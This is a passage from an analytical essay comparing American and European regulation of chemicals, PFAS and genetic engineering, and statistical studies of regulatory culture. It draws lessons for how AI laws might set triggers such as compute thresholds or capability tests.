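Tonnage plays the same role in chemical regulation as training computation does in AI regulation. A company knows the figure before anyone runs a test, and officials can check it against business records. Higher tonnage usually means that more people come into contact with a substance, and it also means more revenue to pay for the tests. However, tonnage doesn't measure how toxic the substance is per gram.

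A company can therefore sell 900 kilograms a year of a potent carcinogen without registering it. Because the threshold applies to each company separately, ten companies could together sell nine tonnes a year without registering. AI developers could similarly keep several related models just below a compute threshold. REACH also exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration at any tonnage.

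An annual figure is especially misleading for substances that persist in the environment. Suppose one company releases half a tonne a year of a chemical that never breaks down, and another releases two tonnes a year of one that loses half its mass every week. REACH would require registration only of the second chemical, even though after 40 years 20 tonnes of the first would have built up in the environment, compared with about 55 kilograms of the second.

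The EU has partly corrected for this. It set the earliest registration deadline for known carcinogens sold in amounts of one tonne or more. For older chemicals sold in amounts of one to ten tonnes, it requires the full set of basic tests only if there are signs of hazard or exposure. This resembles using computation as a first filter for AI models and then looking for dangerous capabilities. However, the second step works only if someone already has signs of the hazard, so part of TSCA's problem remains.

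### PFAS and the state of both laws in 2026

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are the clearest example of chemicals that build up. They are called "forever chemicals" because their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) estimates that about 10,000 exist and that companies make and use more than 1,400. It finds that the EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS but still leaves many unregulated, and that a third of member states do not check whether companies obey the existing restrictions.

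If regulators restrict one PFAS at a time, manufacturers can switch to a closely related one. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway therefore proposed restricting the whole class. They announced their plan in July 2021, after more than a year of gathering evidence. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that ECHA's committee on social and economic effects adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years later. The committee supports a ban with specific exceptions. Legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Companies can meanwhile continue to sell most PFAS.

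The American government has mostly been collecting information. In October 2023 EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report the PFAS they had made or imported since 2011. *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) still discusses the rule's possible next steps.

EPA did try to stop one company, Inhance, from creating a toxic PFAS called PFOA when it treated plastic containers with fluorine. The agency ordered Inhance to stop, using its powers over "significant new uses". In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that EPA could not call the process new because Inhance had used it since 1983. EPA would have to use the slower procedure for existing chemicals. An AI law that applied only to "new" models could cause a similar dispute over an old model that turns out to have a dangerous ability.

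Efforts to strengthen REACH have stalled. In 2020 the Commission promised a revision that would identify all carcinogens regardless of tonnage and require registration of some polymers, closing two of the gaps in the tonnage system. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The stated reason was industry's need for certainty and predictability.

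In January 2026, the US House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill that would change the criteria for regulating new and existing chemicals. The committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026) presents the draft as a way to modernise the law and increase domestic manufacturing. Woodruff (2026), a health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, testified that it would "significantly weaken the law". A narrower Senate draft in February focused on new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Neither draft had become law by the time Democrats won both chambers in November. The House draft is unlikely to pass unchanged, because Republicans and Democrats, who were nearly unanimous in 2016, had split over it.

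### Does administrative culture explain the difference?

Chemical law supports Vogel's point that the United States was often stricter than Europe in the 1970s, despite its supposed culture of waiting for proof. For example, American and British officials examined the same studies of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. The Americans concluded that the pesticides caused cancer and banned most uses, while the British saw no cancer risk and imposed no restrictions. TSCA also covered existing chemicals, at least on paper, while the EU's 1979 law covered only new ones.

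The form of the rules has changed less than their strictness. The 1979 European law already required companies to test a new chemical before selling a tonne or more a year, with further tests at higher tonnages. American law has never had a general requirement of this kind for industrial chemicals. A lasting European preference for data before sale could explain this, but so could inertia, since the officials writing REACH had a working system they could extend.

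Europe's earlier handling of existing chemicals counts against a purely cultural explanation. From 1993 until REACH, European authorities had to assess the risks of these chemicals themselves. They selected about 140 as priorities and had finished assessing only a small number a decade later. European officials had the same burden of proof as American officials and worked about as slowly, and the pace changed when the EU made companies produce the data.

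Jasanoff's account also fits chemical law poorly. It predicts measurable triggers in the United States and more reliance on judgement in Europe, but the EU wrote exact tonnages into its law, while Congress left EPA to define "unreasonable". Simple protection of local industry does not explain REACH either, because Europe had one of the world's largest chemical industries when it adopted the regulation. But that industry's difficulties help explain why the Commission abandoned the revision in 2026. Europe's legal traditions had not changed by then, which supports Vogel's emphasis on politics.

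California is the hardest case for the theory that the United States has a single regulatory culture. In 1986 its voters passed Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. For a carcinogen, a business is exempt if it shows that a lifetime's exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. Placing the burden of proof on the business is close to the position OSHA failed to defend in the *Benzene* case. The law combines this precautionary standard of proof with a typically American method of enforcement, lawsuits by private citizens. Other states have gone further. In 2021 Maine passed a phased ban on almost all products with added PFAS, years before the EU's proposal cleared its scientific review.

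The history of one sector can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that Americans always wait for harm, or show how a rule such as TSCA's testing requirements produces its results. It cannot show that a country regulates everything in the same way. *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), from the Swiss-based risk research centre IRGC, warns that scholars tend to pick prominent examples that fit their argument. It cites Kagan and his co-author Lee Axelrad, who admitted that their case studies could not support "unqualified generalisations" about national legal systems.

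TSCA is a good example of the problem because it is one of the weakest parts of American chemical law. By contrast, Vogel notes, makers of pesticides and food additives must show their products are safe before selling them. IRGC adds that the threat of lawsuits can make American companies cautious where regulation does not. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American public water systems about $10.3 billion over PFAS contamination, while EPA was still finishing its rule for identifying who had made the chemicals.

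## Genetic engineering laws in the United States and Europe

Companies had sold chemicals for decades before TSCA or REACH took effect. Genetic engineering is a closer parallel to AI, because scientists wrote safety rules within a few years of inventing the technique and before it had harmed anyone.

### Containment levels before any known harm

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join a gene from one organism to the DNA of another. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a dangerous gene this way and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

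In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) urged caution even though no accident had occurred, because scientists knew little about how altered bacteria would survive outside a laboratory. Participants agreed that most work could resume under four levels of containment, from minimal to high, matched to the estimated risk of each type of experiment, but that a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, would have to wait. Protection would start high and change as knowledge improved.

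The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA research* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales that applied together. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3, according to how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive if it escaped. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a weakened version of K-12 and laboratory tests showing that a gene it carried would survive outside at a rate of no more than one in 100 million. EK3 required confirmation of this in animals.

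The required level depended mainly on where the inserted DNA came from. These were the rules for putting a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

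Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so researchers could experiment with primate DNA only in the few P4 laboratories.

Researchers could move down one step on either scale if they purified the DNA to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. For bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. Uncertainty therefore led to stricter requirements, which researchers could relax by producing evidence. An AI rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out a capability works the same way.

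Like tonnage in REACH, the source of the DNA was an imperfect measure of danger. A plant gene could be harmful, even though most monkey genes are not. NIH partly corrected for this by requiring more containment for plants that make toxins and by banning six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

### Whom the guidelines bound, and how NIH relaxed them

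NIH could not regulate every laboratory, but it could withhold grants. The lead scientist assessed the hazard, a committee at the scientist's institution certified the facilities, and NIH's grant reviewers checked the assessment. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the researchers they funded. Companies using their own money could ignore the guidelines, although *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most industries chose to comply.

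Congress considered going further in 1977 and 1978, with bills that ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two got through committee, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill that would only have made privately funded laboratories notify the government also failed. Britain used much the same trigger, with similar containment levels and no outright bans on experiments, but in 1978 it made notification a legal duty for companies as well as universities.

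NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. A revised version took effect in December 1978 and included a procedure for further changes, with public notice, an open committee meeting and a final decision by NIH's director. NIH lowered the containment levels for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted most of them in July 1981. According to Johnson, about 80 percent of all studies used that strain, so most of the field was exempt from the rules after five years.

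The absence of accidents would have been a weak reason to do this, because even 3,000 experiments without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate of about one in 1,000. The evidence on K-12 was better because it included an explanation. The strain does not normally settle in the human gut, and lambda, a virus that researchers used to carry genes into it, dies easily in stomach acid. Singer cites a case in which a subject swallowed 100 billion lambda particles and none were detectable afterwards. AI developers rarely have such an explanation for why a model that passed its tests is safe.

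Many of the experts who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee, which by then included more non-biologists, voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

After Asilomar, NIH issued guidelines that imposed burdensome duties on the basis of conjecture, at a time when American culture supposedly required proof. NIH was attaching conditions to its own money, so it did not have to defend the guidelines under a standard like the one in *Benzene*. Asilomar is therefore a poor guide to what an American agency could impose on AI companies that need no grants.

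### Product, process and novelty

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to grow engineered crops outdoors, and governments had to decide which plants needed a review.

The United States' 1986 Coordinated Framework divided the regulation of genetic engineering among three agencies under existing laws, without a new statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the central principle is to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, regardless of the process that produced them. EPA reviews plants that make their own pesticide, the Food and Drug Administration offers developers a voluntary consultation on food safety, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) looks for "plant pests", organisms that can injure plants.

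USDA's trigger has always depended partly on how a plant was made. Under a 1987 rule, it regulates a genetically engineered plant if the plant contains material from a plant pest, if a plant pest was used to make it, or if officials have reason to believe the plant is itself a plant pest. Most early developers used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours, to carry genes into crops, so the rule covered nearly all early engineered crops. It did not apply to conventionally bred plants with the same traits. To have a covered plant released from regulation, the developer has to show USDA that it poses no plant-pest risk.

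European law regulates organisms according to how they were made. Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, and its 2001 replacement, Directive 2001/18, cover any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Such an organism needs a risk assessment and official consent before release. Both directives exempt older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause thousands of random mutations and keep the useful ones.

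Canada requires authorisation for a plant if it has a trait that is new to that crop in the country and could affect the environment, whether the developer used gene editing, radiation or ordinary crossing.

The table shows how the three systems treat an edited canola plant and three variations on it. A company edited the plant with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The edit changes one letter of the plant's own DNA and lets it survive a herbicide that kills all other canola. The company used nothing from a plant pest. The American column covers only USDA, and the European columns cover only the law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

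| Plant | United States | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited to survive the herbicide | No review | Authorisation | Authorisation | Authorisation |
| Same mutation, caused by chemicals | No review | Exempt | Exempt | Authorisation |
| Same tolerance, from a gene inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Review | Authorisation | Authorisation | Authorisation |
| Edited for a disease resistance that Canadian canola already has | No review | Authorisation | Probably treated as conventional, after a check | No authorisation |

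The first two plants could be genetically identical and would have the same effect on neighbouring fields. Only Canada is sure to review both in the same way. It can do so because its trigger is closest to the possible harm, a weed farmers can no longer kill, but officials have to judge what counts as new. The European test is easier to apply if the developer is honest about the method, but a laboratory may not be able to tell which of two identical plants was edited.

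Developers can also design products to avoid a trigger. In 2011 USDA decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass because its developer, Scotts, had inserted the new genes with a gene gun and used no plant-pest material. The grass was still genetically engineered, and herbicide tolerance is the kind of trait that might make a weed harder to control.

In AI regulation, training compute is a process trigger and a tested capability is a product trigger. Two equally dangerous models can therefore face different rules under a compute threshold, just as two identical canola plants can under current EU law.

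### Europe's approval standstill

A trigger determines which plants officials review, but not whether they approve them. The EU approved more than a dozen engineered products under Directive 90/220 and then approved no new ones from October 1998 to May 2004, even though the definition of a GMO stayed the same throughout.

EU approvals of engineered products needed the support of enough national governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food chain. Several countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved. After the EU's new rules took effect in 2004, the Commission ended the standstill by approving a variety of sweet maize on which ministers had failed to agree.

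The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium and caused "undue delay", including in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The panel also found that national bans in six countries were not based on proper risk assessments, which the Commission's own 2000 communication had made a condition of precaution. The EU lost because it had stopped making decisions under its own licensing law. The panel did not decide whether engineered crops are safe or whether Europe may require approval before sale.

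The same AI licensing law could be strict or lenient, depending on how officials run it. If a model cannot go on sale without approval, a government can stop it by never making a decision, without having to prove anything or even refuse approval.

### The 2018 judgment and the European law of 2026

When the EU adopted its 2001 directive on GMOs, it had not considered how the rules should apply to CRISPR. A French farmers' union argued that crops from new mutagenesis techniques should count as GMOs. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended extending the directive's exemption for mutagenesis to the new techniques. In July 2018, in *Confédération paysanne*, the judges instead limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record, partly because the directive rests on the precautionary principle.

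Oddly, a breeder needed approval under the directive to make a single known change to a plant, but not to bombard seeds with radiation and cause thousands of unknown mutations. The judges drew this distinction because the older method had a long record of safe use, which is evidence of safety, and the new one had none. But the danger of a plant depends mostly on its traits rather than on the method used to produce it.

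The EU has since changed the law. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028; until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the regulation the most radical change to EU law on GMOs in three decades.

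The regulation covers plants with targeted mutations or genes from species they could breed with. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like any other plant. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the regulation as a way to get hardier crops that need fewer pesticides.

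At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, so the canola plant will still need authorisation in 2028. The EU now applies three triggers in order: the technique, the size of the genetic change, and the trait.

### An American court restores the 1987 rule

USDA also tried to replace its process trigger while Europe was moving away from its own. USDA's 2020 rule based regulation on a plant's new trait and how that trait works, and exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. *Court Rules USDA's GE Crop Rules Break Law, Must Be Reworked* (Main, 2024) reports that close to 100 plants escaped oversight under the rule.

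Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the rule (*Order re Summary Judgment*, 2024). The court faulted USDA's reasoning on two points but did not find the exempted plants dangerous. In 2017 the department had proposed reviewing engineered plants as possible weeds because the plant-pest test could miss harmful ones, but it dropped the proposal in 2020 without addressing that problem. It had also assumed that conventional breeding is acceptably safe, although a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its own files had called that assumption "not scientifically justified".

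The court upheld another exemption, for combinations of plant and trait that USDA already knew well. The same study had argued against exempting any engineered crop without an initial review, but here USDA acknowledged the disagreement and cited 30 years of its own assessments. An agency can therefore relax a precautionary rule, even against some scientific advice, if it openly addresses that advice. NIH had done much the same in open meetings before relaxing its guidelines.

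The ruling restored the earlier regulations but did not undo past decisions. APHIS (2024), the USDA agency in charge, confirmed that its earlier exemptions remained valid. In May 2026 USDA asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether the agency should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones. The agency had found no distinct set of risks in decades of reviews. Developers still use the old procedure. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes an application that the agency announced on 9 November.

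### Did culture stay the same while the rules changed?

The usual contrast between American regulation of products and European regulation of processes was never exact and is now out of date. Over four decades, the United States and Europe both changed their rules, or tried to, while their legal traditions changed little.

New evidence was part of the reason. The European Food Safety Authority found in 2020 that small targeted edits posed no new kinds of hazard compared with conventional breeding, and USDA pointed to its long experience. Politics mattered too. USDA published its 2017 proposal on the last full day of the Obama administration, and the Trump administration withdrew it that November, citing worries about innovation. In Europe, the Commission defended the new regulation partly by arguing that it would help competitiveness, in the same year that it abandoned its revision of REACH.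 This supports Vogel's view that leaders and public opinion drive changes in strictness.

Some national differences survived. In Europe an authority must still verify that a plant belongs in category 1, whereas the American rule of 2020 let developers judge for themselves. Europe changed course through legislation, and campaigners reversed America's change in court, as Kagan's account of adversarial legalism would predict. Administrative culture predicted who decides and how opponents fight the decision better than it predicted how strict the rule would be.

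### Mad cow disease and public distrust

A rival explanation for Europe's strictness is that officials had lost the public's trust. For years the British government assured people that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, was safe to eat. In March 1996 it admitted that the disease had probably killed people. Shipments of engineered American soybeans began arriving in Europe later that year, when the public put little trust in official assurances about food. This loss of trust can explain why approvals stopped in 1998 and not in 1992, which legal tradition cannot.

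Distrust over BSE does not explain the form of the law, however. Denmark passed a law on genetic engineering in 1986, and the EU adopted its process trigger and its requirement for prior consent in 1990, six years before the British admission. The theory also fits the geography poorly. Britain had by far the most BSE but was not one of the five governments that announced the blockade in 1999. Greece was, though it had not yet found a case. Austria banned an engineered maize in 1997, more than four years before its first case. Distrust can spread across borders, since all these countries shared a food market and the EU institutions that oversaw it. But if it spreads that easily, the theory no longer predicts which governments will be strict.

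Britain's later behaviour suggests that the effect of a food scare can fade. After leaving the EU, it passed a law in 2023 that relaxed the rules for gene-edited plants in England, three years before the EU did the same.

Public distrust also needs a legal route to affect policy. In 2000, engineered corn that EPA had approved only for animal feed turned up in American taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but American regulators kept clearing new crops. In Europe, each approval needed political support, so a few worried governments could stop approvals by withholding their votes. The 1990 law gave governments this power to act on public distrust, and BSE helps explain why they used it.

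## Statistical comparisons of regulation and of public attitudes

Statistical studies cover more than prominent cases such as chemicals and engineered crops. Some score the laws that govern a random sample of risks, while others measure culture in many countries and test whether it correlates with particular attitudes or policies.

### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, made the most systematic comparison of American and European law. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic studies of what people worry about. They removed duplicates and risks specific to other regions, then drew 100 risks at random from the remaining 2,878.

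Two researchers then judged which side had the stricter law on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. A risk's average score therefore also reflects how early each side acted. If the United States restricted a solvent in 1980 and Europe passed an equally strict law in 1990, the risk would score −1 for ten of the 35 years and 0 for the rest, an average of about −0.29. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score and calculated a weighted average in which doubtful scores counted for less.

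Over the whole period, the average for all 100 risks was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs from zero by more than chance could explain. The risks followed very different paths:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift toward greater European strictness | 21 |
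| Shift toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average shifted toward greater strictness in Europe by 0.06, and the unweighted average by 0.12. A risk that goes from stricter in the United States to stricter in Europe changes by two points, so three complete reversals among the 100 risks would shift the average by 0.06, and six would shift it by 0.12. Most of the shift came after about 1990, when Vogel says the transatlantic reversal occurred, but only five risks reversed in the way he describes.

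Europe's stricter regulation of chemicals and engineered crops was not typical even of similar risks. The eight toxic substances in the sample had a weighted average of 0.15 and the nine food and farming risks had an average of 0.03, and neither was statistically significant. The largest gap was for alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, where American law was stricter.

The scores do not lean toward Europe on most risks, although they should if Europeans had a general habit of precaution and Americans one of waiting for proof. The study cannot test Morag-Levine's narrower claim about how much proof courts demand.

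### What the scores leave out

Hammitt and colleagues scored laws as enacted, without checking whether they were enforced. A law like TSCA, which covered existing chemicals on paper but led to few tests, could earn points as soon as it passed.

They also counted missing information as a tie. For 12 of the 33 risks in the "equally strict" group, they had found no regulation on either side. They usually counted laws that were hard to compare as ties too. For instance, American rules let ozone in the air exceed the legal limit once a year, while European rules allowed this 26 times a year but set a lower limit. Both practices make the two sides look more alike than they may have been.

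The scores do not measure how much stricter one law was than another, and the averages give every risk equal weight. "Europe" meant either EU law or the strictest Western European country the researchers could find, and an American state could represent the United States. The averages therefore compare the most cautious governments on each side, so they cannot show whether Germany is more precautionary than Britain.

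The two researchers' weighted scores differed by an average of 0.10, which is more than the shift they were trying to measure. They disagreed partly because European rules were harder to find from the United States. When they believed such rules existed but had few details, one researcher scored a tie and the other gave the point to the United States. But both sets of scores show the same slight shift toward Europe after 1990, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level of the scores. Even so, part of the trend may appear only because older European laws were the hardest to find.

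### Vogel's objections and the reply

Vogel objected that his argument concerned only important risks to health and safety that businesses cause. In their 2013 reply to Vogel and other reviewers, Wiener and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to apply this limit to their sample, and judged that businesses had directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of the 100 risks. All five reversals were among these, so the share of reversals rose only from 5 to about 6 percent.

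Vogel and another reviewer, Adam Burgess, also suspected that Europe would show a larger shift if important risks were given more weight. Wiener and colleagues answered that tobacco and fine-particle pollution, arguably the deadliest risks that either side had studied, had both moved toward greater American precaution since 1990. This is a good reply to the assumption that the big risks all moved toward greater European precaution.

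Their other reply, that the 5 or 6 percent of risks moving toward Europe would have to be many times more important than the rest to support Vogel, is weaker because that percentage is a net figure. 21 risks moved toward Europe and 14 toward the United States. The unweighted shift is 0.11 if we count only where each risk started and finished and treat the 12 irregular ones as unchanged. It would be about 0.31 if the risks that moved toward Europe mattered twice as much as the others, and about −0.04 if those that moved toward the United States did. Modest differences in importance could therefore support Vogel or refute him, and nobody had measured them.

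Burgess acknowledged that Wiener and his co-authors had better evidence but still preferred Vogel's account, partly because he saw precaution as a symbol of European identity. Wiener and colleagues replied that political rhetoric is not evidence of actual regulation. Similarly, a government's speeches about AI safety or innovation may not match the duties in its laws.

A later project could provide the missing weights. In *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*, Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues describe plans to rank risks by size and by how much effort governments put into regulating them, and to add China to the comparison. They also intend to test the "cultural theory" of risk, which can't be tested with national averages because it concerns different ways of life within a society. According to the theory, people who value hierarchy accept industrial risks because they trust the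 experts in charge, while egalitarians are wary of such risks. So far the team has described pilot studies in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands and some preliminary rankings, but no test of the theory.

### Uncertainty avoidance scores and their critics

Predicting a law from culture requires a measure of culture, and researchers most often use Hofstede's. The textbook chapter *Divergent Cultural Characteristics* reproduces his uncertainty avoidance scores, including these seven:

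| Country | Uncertainty avoidance score |
|---|---|
| Japan | 92 |
| France | 86 |
| South Korea | 85 |
| Germany | 65 |
| United States | 46 |
| United Kingdom | 35 |
| China | 30 |

If countries with high scores prefer numerical thresholds, Japan, France and South Korea should rely on them most, and China and Britain least. The cruder prediction that high-scoring countries pass stricter laws already looks doubtful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes South Korea's highest-ranking instrument on general-purpose AI as hard law and Japan's as soft law, although their scores are only seven points apart. France and Germany are 21 points apart but share the EU's AI Act.

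Critics disagree about whether the index measures anything real. The IBM employees whom Hofstede surveyed around the 1970s may not have resembled their fellow citizens then, and are even less likely to now. Some scores also exceed the intended range of 0 to 100, with Greece at 112 and Portugal at 104. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) gives adjusted scores that stay within the range.

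The best evidence for the index comes from Europe. Minkov and Hofstede (2014), in *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension*, built a new measure from a 2010 survey of 25 European countries and Israel. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the original scores in the 17 countries they could compare. But *Are Hofstede's dimensions valid?* (2014), which used survey data from France and Germany, found that uncertainty avoidance was not a valid construct.

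Minkov later changed his mind. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) used answers from more than 50,000 people in 47 countries to questions about work goals and stress similar to Hofstede's. The answers that should have correlated with each other did not, and they did not match the published scores either. Minkov and Kaasa call uncertainty avoidance a misleading artifact of the IBM data.

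These results could all be right if the index measures something that varies across Europe but not across the world. Even then, the index would be a poor tool for explaining AI laws, because most of the European countries where it seems to work share one AI Act, while the largest legal differences are between Europe, the United States and East Asia.

### Attitudes to AI regulation in ten European countries

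In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) looked for a link between the index and public attitudes. They used responses from 7,855 people in ten European countries to a November 2019 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. The survey asked how to make sure that companies develop AI ethically. About 58 percent answered that "public policy intervention is needed", and 18 percent that the industry could deal with the issues itself.

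Wilczek and colleagues used logistic regression, in which a coefficient, B, is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a given answer for each extra point on the index. They controlled for each person's age, sex, education, politics and internet use, and for each country's type of media system. B was −0.001 for government regulation, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.016 for industry self-regulation, which is statistically significant. At face value, France's 21-point lead over Germany would make the odds of accepting self-regulation about 40 percent higher in France, other things being equal.

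That result counts against the expectation that people want government rules when ambiguity makes them uncomfortable. Wilczek and colleagues argue that uncertainty avoidance still matters indirectly, because it affects which risks people worry about. The table shows their coefficients for each step.

| Worry about AI | Link with uncertainty avoidance | Link with wanting government regulation | Link with accepting self-regulation |
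|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to when things go wrong | 0.015 | 0.319 | −0.263 |
| Unclear who is responsible | 0.010 | 0.326 | 0.358 |
| Discrimination | Not significant | 0.736 | −0.163 |

People in countries that scored high on uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to, and people with that worry were more likely to want government regulation and less likely to accept self-regulation. Worry about unclear responsibility was also more common in these countries, but it was associated with support for both kinds of regulation. Worry about discrimination had the strongest link with wanting government regulation but no significant link with uncertainty avoidance.

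The indirect effects are small. Going from Germany's score to France's would add about 8 percentage points to the share of people who worry about having nobody to complain to. Those people are about 8 points more likely than others to want government regulation, so overall support would rise by about 0.6 points. The path through unclear responsibility would add about 0.4 points. Wilczek and colleagues infer each path from links that are separately significant, and do not estimate its overall effect.

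Even these figures are much less certain than a sample of 7,855 suggests. Everyone in a country has the same index score, so the survey covers only ten cultures, two of which, Britain and Ireland, have identical scores. Ordinary logistic regression treats each respondent as independent evidence about culture, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

Controlling for media systems makes this problem worse. It sorts the ten countries into five pairs, such as Germany with Austria and France with Italy, so the estimated effect of culture comes only from differences within pairs. Britain and Ireland have the same score, so their pair contributes nothing. About two-thirds of the remaining variation in scores is between the Czech Republic, at 74, and Poland, at 93. Any other reason why Czechs and Poles disagreed about AI in 2019 could therefore look like an effect of uncertainty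 avoidance. Without any of these adjustments, people in high-scoring countries were slightly less likely to want government regulation, with a correlation of −0.14.

The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT, and its examples were self-driving cars and unfair hiring. Someone who trusted companies with those problems in 2019 might feel differently about a model that could help make a weapon.

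### Readiness to use AI

*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compared Hofstede's scores for a larger sample of 61 countries with a 2024 index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. The index uses 40 indicators to rate how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Countries with higher uncertainty avoidance tended to be less ready, with a correlation of −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in readiness between countries.

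When Komatsu and colleagues put all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions into one model, the link with uncertainty avoidance was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.061). Only individualism and long-term orientation were significant. The model did not include national income. This is a serious gap because wealthy countries can more easily afford data centres and skilled officials, and many of them are also individualistic.

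Individual countries do not fit the pattern well. The United States (uncertainty avoidance score 46) ranked first for readiness, Singapore (8) second and Japan (92) twelfth. Komatsu and colleagues conclude that very different cultures can be ready for AI.

Readiness is also different from regulation. A government may be good at using AI to process tax returns but have no rules for the companies that develop it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can have strong technical capacity and few regulations.

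*The hidden driver of AI success*, from the Queensland University of Technology, comes closer to official policy by looking at national AI strategies. Across 33 countries, the researchers found that culture predicted readiness far better than the ambition of a country's strategy did. But they write that culture "only loosely informs strategy" because governments also imitate one another and respond to political cycles. This fits the idea that copying can hide any effect culture has on policy. However, a government can announce an ambitious strategy without imposing any legal duties.

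Nobody seems to have published a study that uses measures of culture to predict what AI laws require. Researchers now have more of the data they would need. For example, the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence on whether governments carry out their policies. A good test would also need to record what triggers each legal duty and who bears the burden of proof. It would have to control for national income and the size of the AI industry, and count the EU's AI Act once rather than once per member state.

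### Perceiving risk and disliking it

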